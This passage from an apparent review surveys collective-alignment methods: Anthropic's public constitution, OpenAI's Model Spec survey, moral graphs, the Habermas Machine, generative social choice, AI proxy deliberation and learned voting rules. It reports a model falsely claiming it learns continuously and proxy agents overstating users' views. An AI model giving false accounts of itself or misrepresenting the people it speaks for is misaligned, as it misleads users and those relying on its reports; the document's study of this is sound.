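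Huang and colleagues think the organisers' 21 starting statements made little difference, since only the first few voters were more likely to see them. Yet at least nine of them won public endorsement and appear in the final constitution, either alone or merged with participants' versions.

Participants never voted on the 75 principles as the model received them. The organisers could have put the merged principles to a second vote. Alternatively, a model could draft a common statement for the group to judge, as the Habermas Machine does.

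### What the public's rules changed

Anthropic trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and it more often described good behaviour than bad.

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language (MMLU test) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
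| School mathematics (GSM8K test) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, rated by people (Elo points) | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, rated by people (Elo points) | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |

A lead of 22 Elo points means winning about 53% of comparisons, so raters found the model with Anthropic's constitution very slightly more harmless. The public's rules barely reduced the model's ability.

The public model's best result was on social bias. The BBQ test asks questions that a short text doesn't answer and checks whether the model answers with a stereotype. The public model showed less bias in all nine categories, with the largest improvements in disability and physical appearance. The improvement on disability fits the public's rule about people with disabilities. Anthropic calls the difference in bias clear but small. However, the researchers trained only one model on each constitution, so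 they can't say how much the scores would vary if they repeated the training.

On OpinionQA, which compares a model's answers to opinion polls with Americans' answers, both models were slightly closer to liberals than to conservatives. The public model was two to three percentage points further than the other model from every political group. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model declined to give opinions more often, probably as a result of the public's rules on impartiality. If so, following the public's wishes made the model's answers less like the public's own. Designers have to decide whether a representative chatbot should share people's opinions or behave as they want it to. A chatbot that withholds political opinions seems a good way to represent a divided public.

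The researchers had no direct measure of whether the model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely such models follow specific principles. In one example, the public model refused to tell a very scary story, as its rules suggest. In another, when asked whether it could learn new things, it falsely replied that it was continuously learning and improving. Huang and colleagues link this reply to a principle about "learning from mistakes and improvement", which the model apparently followed at the expense of several others about honesty.

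Anthropic also trained both models on the same set of prompts, which it calls "likely a mistake". Some of the public's principles may have been irrelevant to all of those prompts, in which case the votes for them would not have affected the model.

The high level of agreement may reflect some common ground across partisan divides, as Huang and colleagues believe, but Polis tends to produce agreement on any subject. In Gelauff's 119 conversations, about 82% of the statements with at least ten votes drew more agreement than disagreement.

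### OpenAI's worldwide survey

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked people about particular answers instead of general rules. The company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all able to read English and a third of them living in the United States. Each person saw between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained their choices.

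The company compared these rankings with its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. It had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers by applying the Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the participants agreed with each other. OpenAI notes that some of the agreement may come from the ranker's earlier training on human preferences rather than from the Spec.

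OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposals. In one, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, suggested changes to the Spec and tested whether they made the ranker agree more with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and suggested changes, and a model checked them against the reasons people had given. The researcher noticed that people would want the chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. OpenAI then reviewed all the proposals internally.

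OpenAI accepted some changes, postponed others and rejected the rest. It adopted a reworded clause on political content, according to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), which reproduces the company's lists. It did not adopt proposals on political content tailored to particular audiences or on erotica. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the concern with tailored political content was its potential use to target individuals on a large scale, and that OpenAI deferred the question of erotica for consenting adults.

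The worry about political targeting is reasonable, and participants had little chance to consider it. They judged single answers, and the harm from persuasive messages is hard to see until someone sends them in bulk. But OpenAI made the decisions, with the public as advisers. The company says it is less likely to accept public changes to the rules that rank highest in the Spec. It also looked for preferences that most people shared, left disagreement among participants to future research, and did not ask them about the final proposals.

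Anthropic gave the public more power than OpenAI did, since its staff trained a model on whatever passed the cut-off. But that model was an experiment, whereas OpenAI consulted the public on rules that apply to its actual products. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, argue that people should have a say at every stage of development, from whether to build a system at all to what data it learns from. Both projects consulted them at only one stage. OpenAI may go further, since its *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the forms of public feedback it is investing in.

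### Should anyone vote on values?

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, think averaging and voting are both the wrong way to combine values, for two reasons. First, values depend on context, so people who seem to disagree may be thinking of different situations, and an average loses the information about which value suits which situation. Second, people learn. Someone may realise that an earlier value missed what mattered, but a rule based on the middle of opinion gives that insight no more weight than the view it replaced.

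They also doubt that Polis collects values. Its statements are a mixture of policies, goals and vague hopes, and two people may agree with the same statement for different reasons. The criticism fits "Choose the response that has the most good qualities", which made it into the constitution. But some of their other examples, such as "The AI should not give advice", are statements that Polis voters had rejected.

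In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) tested whether vague rules have an advantage in a system that rewards broad agreement. They used four Polis consultations, one about Uber in Taiwan and three about climate policy in Austria, and measured a statement's ambiguity by how much simulated readers disagreed about what it would permit. More ambiguous statements did not reliably win more support across groups. This is only weak evidence against such an advantage, because the simulated readers matched human ones only moderately well (a correlation of 0.48, on one subject). Vagueness can still do harm later, when a grader model has to apply the rule. The same paper cites a finding that different models applying one constitution agree only 73% of the time.

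Klingefjord and colleagues propose a *moral graph*, a map of which values people consider wiser than others in a given context. They define a value as something a person looks for when choosing, and cares about for its own sake. If you are picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend, you want it to be open and you want it to be intimate, but only the second expresses a value. They build the graph in four steps:

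1. A chatbot interviews each participant about a difficult question and writes a "values card", which lists what that person would pay attention to in answering it.
2. A language model groups similar cards and writes short stories in which someone moves from one value to another.
3. Participants read three of these stories and say whether the person became wiser.
4. If most say yes, the graph gets an arrow from the first value to the second, labelled with the context.

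A new value counts as wiser than an old one if someone who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the old one, because the new value clarifies what mattered or balances it against something else. Each judgement that one value is wiser than another is recorded as an arrow pointing to the wiser value. PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, then scores the values, giving more weight to arrows from values that have themselves received arrows. If people judge A wiser than B, and D wiser than A, then A and D receive one arrow each. With PageRank's usual setting, D scores 47%, A 34% and B 18%. D scores higher than A because its arrow comes from a value that has also received one.

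The researchers tried this with 500 Americans, chosen to match the population in age, sex and politics. Each participant picked one of three questions, such as what to say to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. About 89% felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value had been placed fairly. The method also did better than two Polis exercises with similar samples on every legitimacy question the researchers compared.

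The researchers hoped that the graph would bring out expertise without anyone naming the experts. They found 60 conversations in which a participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The value that came up most in these, "Informed Autonomy", rose to the top of the graph as more people took part, while its rank by direct votes fell slightly. The example is promising, but it covers one value on one subject, and only about 13 of those 60 people had expressed that value.

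The method still relies on voting. A majority decides each arrow, and PageRank combines the results. Participants are asked "is this an improvement?" instead of "do you agree?", which does seem a better question. But the model writes each story to make the change look like a gain in wisdom, so the story supports only one direction. A fair test would show other participants the same two values with a story supporting the opposite change. Klingefjord and colleagues recognise that a persuasive story could sway people and that the model's biases could affect what it writes.

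The interviews also change what people can say. The chatbot treats "abortion is murder" as a slogan and asks about choices the person has made until it has a card describing what they pay attention to. This makes agreement easier to find, but some people mean the sentence literally, as a claim about what is right, and the graph can't record that claim. For conflicts where no wiser value satisfies both sides, the researchers suggest separate models or, ultimately, a vote. They had not yet trained a model on the graph, so how one would behave was unknown.

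### What organised voters could do

Multiplying the groups' agreement protects minorities, but it also lets a small number of people block a rule. Suppose groups A and B have 700 and 300 members, and 90% of each support a rule, so the score is 0.81. Then 37 more people join, who vote as members of B usually do on everything else but reject this rule. If Polis places them in B, support in B falls to 270 out of 337, or 80%, and the score drops to 0.721. The rule fails, although 87% of all voters still want it. If the newcomers voted distinctively enough to form a third group, they could bring the score to zero.

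Organised voters could keep rules they dislike out of a constitution much more easily than they could add rules they want, because adding a rule takes high agreement in every group. The Anthropic experiment was fairly safe from this, because a survey company chose the participants. A vote open to anyone with a public link would not be, and Gelauff had to exclude two Polis conversations over doubts about the integrity of the votes.

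The moral graph may be easier for a group to manipulate. Its 500 participants each read three stories, which produced about 1,500 judgements on at least 100 pairs of values. That is at most 15 judgements per pair on average, so eight people could decide the arrow between a typical pair. The software also picks stories that resemble the value a participant has just described, so group members who described values close to their target would probably get to vote on it. Klingefjord and colleagues claim only that the method is robust against well-meaning people who repeat slogans, and they leave malicious participants to later work.

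At OpenAI, a coordinated group would have had to get through recruitment and then through a review that could reject anything. Staff control makes a system harder for outsiders to capture, but it gives the final say to the people whose influence these projects were meant to reduce.

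## The Habermas Machine: a trained model that drafts group statements

In Anthropic's experiment, three people merged the public's rules, and nobody voted on the merged versions. In the Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind, a language model merges group members' views into a statement, and the members then give their opinions of it. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested the system with 5,734 people in the UK in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people who reason together under ideal conditions will come to agree.

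The system writes a paragraph that a small group can endorse on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The paragraph is a statement for the group, not a set of values for an AI system to act on. A developer could add such a paragraph to a chatbot's constitution, but the experiments did not try this.

### From opinions to a statement

Groups of about five people worked through three questions in an hour without ever talking to each other. Each question went as follows:

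1. Each person had five minutes to write down their opinion in private. The average length was 65 words.
2. A language model read all the opinions and drafted 16 candidate statements.
3. Another model predicted, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the 16 drafts.
4. A voting rule combined the predicted rankings and picked a winner. The system repeated steps 2 to 4 to get several winners.
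5. The participants ranked these winners themselves, and the same voting rule chose one.
6. Each person wrote a private critique of the chosen statement. The system used the critiques to produce revised statements, and the participants ranked those too.
7. The participants said whether they preferred the original winner or the revised one.

The drafting and predicting models are both versions of Chinchilla, an older DeepMind language model. The team trained the drafting model on statements that earlier participants had rated highly. They trained the predicting model on earlier participants' rankings, using the same Bradley–Terry formula as a chatbot's reward model. Unlike a reward model, the predicting model gives each draft a separate score for each person.

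The Habermas Machine uses a fixed voting rule, the Schulze method, whereas in some other systems a network learns the rule. The Schulze method compares the statements in pairs, and a statement that beats every other by a majority wins. If the majorities form a cycle, the method compares chains of majority wins, where each chain is as strong as its weakest win. In the earlier example of 23 voters, 12 prefer A to B, 13 prefer B to C and 15 prefer C to A. A's chain to B is the direct win, with a strength of 12. B's chain to A runs through C and has a strength of 13, so B ranks above A. B also ranks above C, by 13 to 12, and wins.

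Tessler and colleagues wanted a voting rule that stops near-copies of a draft from splitting the vote. In the example of the dying relative, the Schulze method elects answer A whether or not anyone adds a clumsier version of B. But if a majority of the group, say three people out of five, shares a favourite draft, that draft wins, however much the others dislike it. Any protection for a minority has to come from the drafts, the critiques and the majority's willingness to accept a compromise.

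Both the trained and the fixed parts seem to matter. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) later said in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the simulated election contributed most to producing statements that people endorsed. But the election can choose only among the drafts it receives, so the drafting model is still essential to combining people's views.

### Comparison with human mediators

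To compare the machine with human mediators, the team recruited 75 groups of six (439 participants) and randomly chose one member of each group to mediate. The team trained the mediators and promised them a bonus for each of their statements that the group preferred. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time.

The lead over amateurs is modest, and the comparison had no critique stage. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the team adjusted for length. Another 155 people, from outside the groups, rated the machine's statements clearer and more informative. Their ratings did not differ significantly on how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view, the questions that matter most for representativeness.

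The critiques improved the statements. In the three main cohorts, with 1,692 people in 349 groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because it came later and they had put work into it. The team therefore ran another experiment, with 245 people, in which only some of the later statements incorporated the critiques. Participants ranked those statements higher.

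### What happened to disagreement

Before and after the discussions, participants said how much they agreed with a position on each question. The team measured a group's agreement as the gap between the percentages of members on each side, so a group split four to one scores 60 and a unanimous group scores 100. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. In one cohort, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

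Reading other people's opinions doesn't seem to explain the convergence. Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without any mediation, and their groups' agreement did not change. But views converged by a similar amount in rounds where the group preferred the human mediator's statement, so the cause may be private mediation in general, whether by a human or the machine.

The side that started with a majority gained supporters from the process more often than the side that started with a minority, in 29% to 32% of rounds compared with 20% to 26%.

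The team also held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the UK population. All the groups discussed the same nine questions, and on five of them opinion tended to shift in the same direction across groups. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75% and support for making asylum easier to get from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit did not change.

The language model's own leanings could have shifted everyone's views in the same direction. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups whose statements leaned towards one side also moved towards that side, and found no significant relationship. However, the estimated effect was positive (p = 0.15), so a small influence remains possible.

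### How much the minority's opinions counted

To measure a minority's influence on the group statements, the team used a sentence encoder, a program that turns a text into a list of 768 numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each question, they encoded one sentence that clearly agreed, such as "Yes, I agree. We should raise taxes", and one that clearly disagreed. They used the line between the two as a scale and placed every opinion and group statement on it. They then found the weighted average of the members' positions that best matched the statements' positions.

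Suppose this scale runs from 0 (full disagreement) to 100 (full agreement), and the majority's opinions average 80 and the minority's 20. The minority's weight is then (80 − 62.6)/60 = 0.29 in a statement at 62.6 and 0.36 in one at 58.4.

Tessler and colleagues found that minorities, who made up 29% of their groups on average, had a weight of 0.29 in the original statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. The researchers suggest that the original statement appeals to the majority, so the minority criticises it, and the revision then moves towards the minority's view.

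The method measures a statement's stance, not whether it includes the minority's reasons. It measures stance only roughly, since positions on the scale accounted for only 41% of the variation in how people rated their own views. A vague statement would probably land near the middle. In the example, a statement at 50 would appear to give the minority a weight of one half, even if it included nothing that anyone in the minority had written. The increase to 0.36 could therefore come from including more of the minority's arguments or from softening the wording.

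### Whether agreement is the right goal

The team trained both models to produce statements that people would endorse, and several critics think this rests on a misunderstanding of what deliberation is for. Volpe's *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* questions the nature of the agreement that such a system generates. Zaghouani's *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises the argument: Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be organised around reaching a consensus. Its value lies in people working out their views by exchanging reasons.

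*Towards Automating Deliberation?* (Palomo Hernández, 2025) objects that the design gives humans a secondary role, since they write, rank and criticise alone and never have to answer another person's objection. *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation* (Oleart and Palomo Hernández, 2025) describes the machine as part of a harmful habit of treating democracy's problems as technical ones. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts the statistics but argues that AI should support the human relationships that are part of democratic participation.

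Tessler and colleagues reply that common ground need not mean a shared opinion. A statement can say that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, and people may endorse it as a fair record of the discussion. This is a good answer to the charge that the system can only write bland compromises. But training for endorsement does not distinguish an accurate record from a pleasing one. If four people accept a practice and the fifth thinks it gravely wrong, the statement that all five like best may mention the objection only in passing. The rise in agreement is also an improvement only if the groups moved towards better views, which the experiments could not test.

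Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) discuss the political scientist James Fishkin's argument that mass participation, careful deliberation and political equality tend to conflict. A referendum includes everyone equally but involves little deliberation, while a citizens' assembly deliberates but has room for few people.

The experiments went no further than groups of five. To reach a thousand people, Tessler and colleagues propose 100 tables of ten. The machine would find a statement for each table, combine the tables' statements in clusters of ten, and then combine the ten clusters' statements. People could inspect the statements at every level, which is an advantage. But if each stage simply followed its majority, six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters, or 216 of the 1,000, could decide the outcome. A 30% minority spread at random, however, would have a majority at only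 about one table in twenty, so its views could disappear before the later stages.

The machine does not check facts, so ill-informed opinions can produce an ill-informed statement. Tessler and colleagues suggest that AI systems could brief participants or help them express themselves, but recognise that such help could become manipulation. The machine treats participants equally by giving each person's predicted ranking the same weight. However, the predictions may be worse for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words, in which case their votes would partly misrepresent their views. The suggested remedy is to show participants their predicted rankings and let them make corrections.

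Zaghouani proposes letting people challenge the statement itself. The system would link each clause to the contributions behind it, partly by removing a contribution, regenerating the text and seeing what changed. Participants could challenge up to three clauses per round, or more if they belonged to an under-represented group. This would make it much easier to find out whose views had shaped a sentence, but the design has not yet been tested.

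### Several statements with a guarantee

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) describes another response to disagreement, a method that returns a short list of statements instead of a single one. Each statement represents an equal share of the participants, so if 100 people get five statements, each statement represents 20 people.

The method needs a language model to do two things: predict how well a statement would capture a given person's view, and write a statement that suits a given set of people. It then works as follows:

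1. Find the statement that would best suit some 20 of the participants, judged by how well it suits the least satisfied of them.
2. Add it to the list and assign it to the 20 people it suits best.
3. Set those people aside and repeat with the rest until everyone has a statement.

The guarantee is that no large group with a shared view gets ignored. Suppose people rate statements from 0 to 6. A list fails the guarantee if at least 20 people all rate some other statement 5 or higher but rate the statements assigned to them below 5. The same rule applies at every other rating level.

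Suppose there were such a group. At the start of the first round in which the method assigned a statement to any of its members, the whole group was still available, so the method could have picked the statement that all of them rate at least 5. It must therefore have picked one that all 20 people assigned to it rate at least 5. At least one of those people belongs to the group, so the group's members cannot all have received statements they rate below 5.

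The guarantee covers every statement that anyone could write, not just those that participants proposed. It also reflects the size of each camp. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) gives an example in which nine people hold one opinion and one person holds the opposite. A list with one statement for each side would include everybody but mislead readers about the balance. The guarantee requires giving nine-tenths of the space to the opinion that nine-tenths of the people hold.

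The proof assumes that the model's predictions and drafts are perfect, which they aren't. In tests with OpenAI's GPT-4o, predicted ratings were off by an average of 0.93 points on the seven-point scale. Boehmer and colleagues prove that the guarantee weakens gradually as such errors grow. With larger errors, a neglected group must be bigger, or have more to gain from another statement, for the method to be certain to prevent the neglect.

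Fish and colleagues tried the method on abortion, a subject on which a single consensus statement would probably contain very little. They asked 100 US residents for their views and generated five statements. Three were clearly pro-choice and one was pro-life. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but support for it being legal in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 people then rated the statements, and the researchers matched 20 people to each one to maximize the average rating. Of the 100, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

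Simply asking GPT-4o for five representative statements did nearly as well, with 78. The guarantee probably matters more when the list a model produces on its own is less representative.

A list of statements preserves disagreement but leaves the decision to somebody else. It would suit a chatbot that has to explain what people think about abortion, but a program that allocates kidneys would still need a way to pick a patient.

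### Sending an AI representative

Both methods require people to write down their views on each question, which limits how many questions they can consider. Habermolt, a public website, removes that limit by having AI agents deliberate for people who aren't there. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) reports on 140 deliberations involving 159 agents.

An agent interviews its user and keeps notes on what they value. It regularly checks the open deliberations and joins those for which it judges its notes sufficient. It writes an opinion on the user's behalf, may propose a group statement, and ranks the statements proposed by all the agents. The Schulze method then picks the winner. Users can correct anything their agent has written, and the site updates the result.

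The agents' opinions were suspiciously similar. On a scale where 1 means identical, opinions that agents wrote from their notes had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 when the agent had first interviewed the user about the subject, though only 33 opinions came from interviews. Longer notes did not make opinions more distinctive. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words. Low and colleagues suspect that the opinions partly reflected the language models' own views. If so, the models have an unacknowledged influence on every deliberation.

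Few users noticed or corrected this. Only 8 of the 91 people whose agents ran on the site's own software ever revised an opinion. Users who explained what was wrong often complained that the agent had overstated their view. One user, for example, had "essential" changed to "supporting" in a sentence about AI as infrastructure. These explanations come from only a dozen exchanges, about half of them prompted by an email that pointed out risky passages.

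Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a group statement from the same opinions. Habermolt's own method gave the most representative statements, but they were vaguer than those from a single model told to be specific. A statement that names who must do what will lose some supporters. The comparison covered ten deliberations, and language models judged the statements, so it does not show which ones the users would have chosen.

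AI stand-ins may also agree too readily. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, gave agents the answers that members of 100 human groups had held before discussing a logic puzzle. The agents reached full consensus far more often than the humans had. The gap was still 34 to 44 percentage points after adjusting for people who never spoke up, and the agents' agreement did not indicate that their answer was right. The study did not test ethical questions, but if agents behave similarly on them, consensus among AI representatives would be poor evidence of consensus among the people they represent.

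### Whether overstating a view pays

There seem to be no published tests of whether people can steer the Habermas Machine by exaggerating their opinions. In 2026 Tessler and colleagues acknowledged that the system assumes sincere input and called for researchers to try to manipulate it.

The design gives some reason to trust the vote. Tessler and colleagues note that adding up strengths of preference would reward people who overstate them, whereas a ranking records only the order. If the drafts fall on a scale from strongly for to strongly against, and preferences are single-peaked along it, the Schulze method picks the median participant's favourite. Exaggerating then doesn't help, just as it doesn't when scores are combined by taking their median. Where the drafts differ in more complicated ways, Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem applies, and a participant can sometimes get a better result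 by submitting a false ranking.

The drafting stage looks easier to influence. Every opinion goes into the model that writes the drafts, and no rule limits how much one forceful paragraph can change them. Because the revised statements give extra weight to minorities, people who want to change the statement may also benefit from overstating their objections. Only an experiment could show whether this works on the trained model.

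The nearest evidence comes from other systems. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, found that adversarial contributions could shift the consensus statements written by off-the-shelf models, especially when opinion was evenly divided. The study used opinions from a 2023 UK experiment but did not test the Habermas Machine, and it examined attempts to hijack the model rather than exaggerated opinions.

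In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups discussed how to divide money between charities while a language model facilitated. The model did not significantly increase consensus, which was already high without it. In the transcripts, its summaries often repeated unusual proposals. This could give even an extreme proposal more influence by making it seem more legitimate or turning it into a reference point for the discussion.

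Fish and colleagues suggest a safeguard for their method that does not require trusting the model. Participants would vote on the generated list alongside statements written by other participants. The organisers would adopt the list only if no participant's statement had enough support to show that the list had neglected a group.

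## Neural networks trained to combine votes

The Habermas Machine uses trained models to draft statements and predict rankings, but a fixed rule counts the votes. In the fullest form of learned aggregation, a neural network replaces that rule and learns through training how to pick a winner from everyone's rankings or scores. Anil and Bao (2021) argue for this in *Learning to Elect* because some voting rules take too long to compute for large elections, and because for many goals nobody knows which rule would be best.

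### Treating all voters and all options alike

An ordinary network reads ballots in a fixed order, so it could learn to give more weight to whichever ballot comes first. Anil and Bao used designs that make this impossible. The simplest, called DeepSets, works as follows:

1. One small network turns each ballot into a list of numbers, using the same calculation for every voter.
2. The program adds up the lists.
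3. Another network turns the total into a score for each option, and the highest score wins.

A sum is the same in any order, so swapping two voters' ballots can't change the result, whatever the network has learned. In the earlier example of 23 voters, step 1 might turn the ballot "A, B, C" into the numbers 2, 1 and 0. The totals would then be 20, 24 and 25, and C would win, as under the Borda count. If step 1 instead recorded which option each voter preferred in every pair, the totals would give the size of each majority, and step 3 could apply a rule based on pairwise contests.

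This design does not guarantee neutrality, which means treating all options alike. Its options have fixed numbers, so it could still learn to favour option 1. Li, Shah and Giusti (2026), in *Learning Resilient Elections with Adversarial GNNs*, solve this by representing an election as a network in which each voter and each option is a point. The line between a voter and an option carries the score that the voter gave that option. The program updates every option's point with the same calculation, then turns the results into probabilities of winning. The options have no numbers or names, so if two options swap all their scores, they also swap their chances of winning.

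Networks with neutrality built in seem to need much less training data. Li and colleagues' network learned to reproduce the Borda count perfectly from 100,000 simulated elections, while DeepSets networks trained on the same data got fewer than half the winners right. Anil and Bao's larger DeepSets network had reached 96%, but trained on about 20 million elections.

### Copying a rule or pursuing a goal

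Both teams trained their networks mostly on simulated voters. In Anil and Bao's version, a program gives each voter a value for every option and converts the values into a ranking. To teach the network a known rule, the program applies that rule to the rankings to find the right winner. To teach it a goal, such as the greatest total value, the program finds the best option from the values themselves. The network receives only the rankings, and training adjusts it to name the right winner as often as possible.

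| Rule to copy | Anil and Bao's best design, up to 99 voters and 29 options | Li and colleagues, 100 voters and 20 options |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality (most first places) | 100% | 92% |
| Borda count | 99% | 100% |
| Copeland (most majority wins) | 82% | 78% |
| Maximin (least bad worst contest) | 80% | 70% |
| Instant runoff | not tested | 49% |

The right-hand column is a harder test because Li and colleagues trained on no more than 50 voters and 10 options. Even so, a network that gets half of instant-runoff elections wrong has not learned the rule. Accuracy was higher on real votes, probably because those elections had clearer winners. Anil and Bao's best design got 98% to 100% right on people's rankings of sushi, puzzles and films.

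When the goal was the greatest total value, the same design found the best option in 68% of simulated elections, compared with 56% for the Borda count and 42% for plurality. Rankings don't record how strongly people feel, so no method that receives only rankings could find the best option every time.

The network makes up for this missing information with what it learned about the simulated voters, so the simulation's designers have a lot of influence. Theorists already know which rule produces the most total value on average. It scores each place on a ballot by the average value that voters attach to the option they put there. Anil and Bao's simulated voters each divide one point among the options. If every division among three options is equally likely, a voter's first choice is worth 0.61 on average, the second 0.28 and the third 0.11. With those scores, the 23 ballots give B 8.1 points,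 C 7.7 and A 7.2, so B wins. If the designers instead assume that voters are nearly indifferent, the gaps between places become almost equal, the rule approaches the Borda count, and C wins with the same ballots.

Giving every voter one point to divide is a moral choice, like giving every preference vector the same length. Treating a ranking as a sign of personal benefit is a further problem for ethical questions, because someone who thinks a lie is wrong may gain nothing if the system refuses to tell it.

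Li and colleagues train without labelling a correct winner. Their loss is the negative expected welfare of the network's choice, so a near miss is penalised less than a terrible choice. Suppose that, given the ballots, option A has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth nothing, while B is certainly worth 8. A network trained to name the best option picks A, which is best 60% of the time but worth only 6 on average, whereas one trained on welfare picks B. In their tests with rankings, training on welfare produced better outcomes, although in many of them the network picked the best option less often.

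### Copying results without the principles

A network can copy a voting rule's results well and still break the principles behind the rule. In *Learning How to Vote with Principles*, Hornischer and Terzopoulou (2025) trained three kinds of network to imitate plurality, Borda and Copeland in simulated elections with up to 77 voters and 7 options. One kind averaged the voters' ballots, so it treated voters alike by design. It reproduced plurality's results with an error of 4.6%, but in 19.5% of elections it violated neutrality, the requirement to treat all options alike, which plurality always satisfies. In an ethical vote, "tell the truth" could then win when it is first on the list and lose when it is third.

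The neutrality test is stricter than the accuracy test, because Hornischer and Terzopoulou renamed the options in 50 random ways and counted a violation if the winner changed even once. If errors were spread evenly at a rate of 4.6%, most elections with four or more options would fail at least one of the 50 checks. The network's mistakes are therefore probably concentrated in a minority of elections, presumably close ones. This is not very reassuring, because the choice of rule matters most in close elections.

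The results for other principles were mixed:

- **Anonymity.** The two kinds of network that did not average ballots often changed the winner when voters swapped places.
- **Unanimity.** No network ever elected an option when every voter preferred some other option to it.
- **Majority winners.** The Condorcet principle requires electing any option that beats every other by a majority. One network did this in 79.75% of the elections that had such an option, more often than the rule it was copying, which managed 73.25%.
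- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** Networks broke this about as often as the rules they copied, or less often.

An and Du suggest two reasons why an accurate network can still violate voting principles. Many principles matter only in rare elections that the training data may never include. Principles also concern how the result should change when the ballots change, whereas training treats each election separately.

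Hornischer and Terzopoulou tried to teach networks neutrality by training them on copies of elections with the options renamed. These copies improved neutrality no more reliably than the same number of new elections. They did reduce the amount of original data needed for accuracy, which could be useful when real votes are scarce.

### Putting the principles into the loss

Hornischer and Terzopoulou then trained the network without a rule to copy, penalising it for breaking principles instead. The penalty for breaking unanimity grows with the score the network gives to any option that every voter ranks below the same alternative. Another penalty applies when the network elects nobody, because a network that never chose a winner would break hardly any principles.

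They guaranteed neutrality in their best network by running it on every possible renaming of the options and averaging the results. With five options, that means 120 runs per election. The following figures come from simulated elections with up to 55 voters and 5 options:

| Rule | Neutrality | Majority winners | Independence | Average over five principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 100% | 80.2% | 28.5% | 81.8% |
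| Borda count | 100% | 95.5% | 37.2% | 86.5% |
| Copeland | 100% | 100% | 28.0% | 85.6% |
| Stable Voting | 100% | 100% | 43.0% | 88.6% |
| Network, without averaging over names | 72.5% | 94.2% | 41.8% | 81.7% |
| Network, with averaging over names | 100% | 96.8% | 41.2% | 87.6% |

All six scored 100% on anonymity and unanimity. Stable Voting, a recent rule based on pairwise majorities, scored slightly higher than the network here and slightly lower when the researchers averaged five rounds of checks. The network therefore did about as well as the best human-designed rule. Its rule was also new, since even the most similar known rule in the comparison gave a different result in about 9% of elections.

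The researchers chose to weight each principle equally in the average. None of the five principles protects minorities, so the same people can lose every vote even if a network satisfies all five. In the example of the dying relative, the penalty for ignoring majority winners would push a network towards answer A, which 60 people put first and 40 put last.

### Training against voters who lie

Li and colleagues tried to make a learned voting rule resist manipulation by training it alongside a second network that turned strategic voters' real preferences into the ballots they submitted. The second network learned to raise each strategic voter's own expected benefit, while the voting network learned to keep welfare high despite the false ballots. On average, 20% of voters used the strategic network and the rest voted honestly.

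The researchers then froze the voting network and trained a new strategic network against it. The result depended on what the strategic voters knew:

| Strategic voters know | Result against a new strategic network |
|---|---|
| Only their own preferences | Resilient in every setting |
| Everybody's preferences | Resilient in six of nine settings |
| Who would win if everyone were honest | Not reliably resilient |

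The nine settings combined different sets of preferences with three goals: total value, the product of people's values, and the value to the worst-off person. Strategic voting still lowered welfare in all of them, but adversarial training usually reduced the loss. Welfare also stayed high when the voting network could continue training against its opponents. This approach would suit a system whose designers can adjust the rule after each vote, though contributors might object to a rule that keeps changing.

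The weak result in the last row matters in practice because opinion polls often give voters a good idea of who would win. The tests of resistance were also small, using simulated elections with 75 voters and 15 options and smaller ones based on film ratings. Li and colleagues did not test other proportions of strategic voters or repeated elections, in which people could learn from earlier results.

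### Why beating one opponent is not a proof

A proof of strategyproofness covers every possible set of preferences and every possible lie, whereas a trained opponent tries only the lies it finds in training and can miss a profitable one, as happens with trained auctions. An and Du point out that even stronger searches test only the kinds of opponent their designers thought of, and that a rule can overfit to those opponents.

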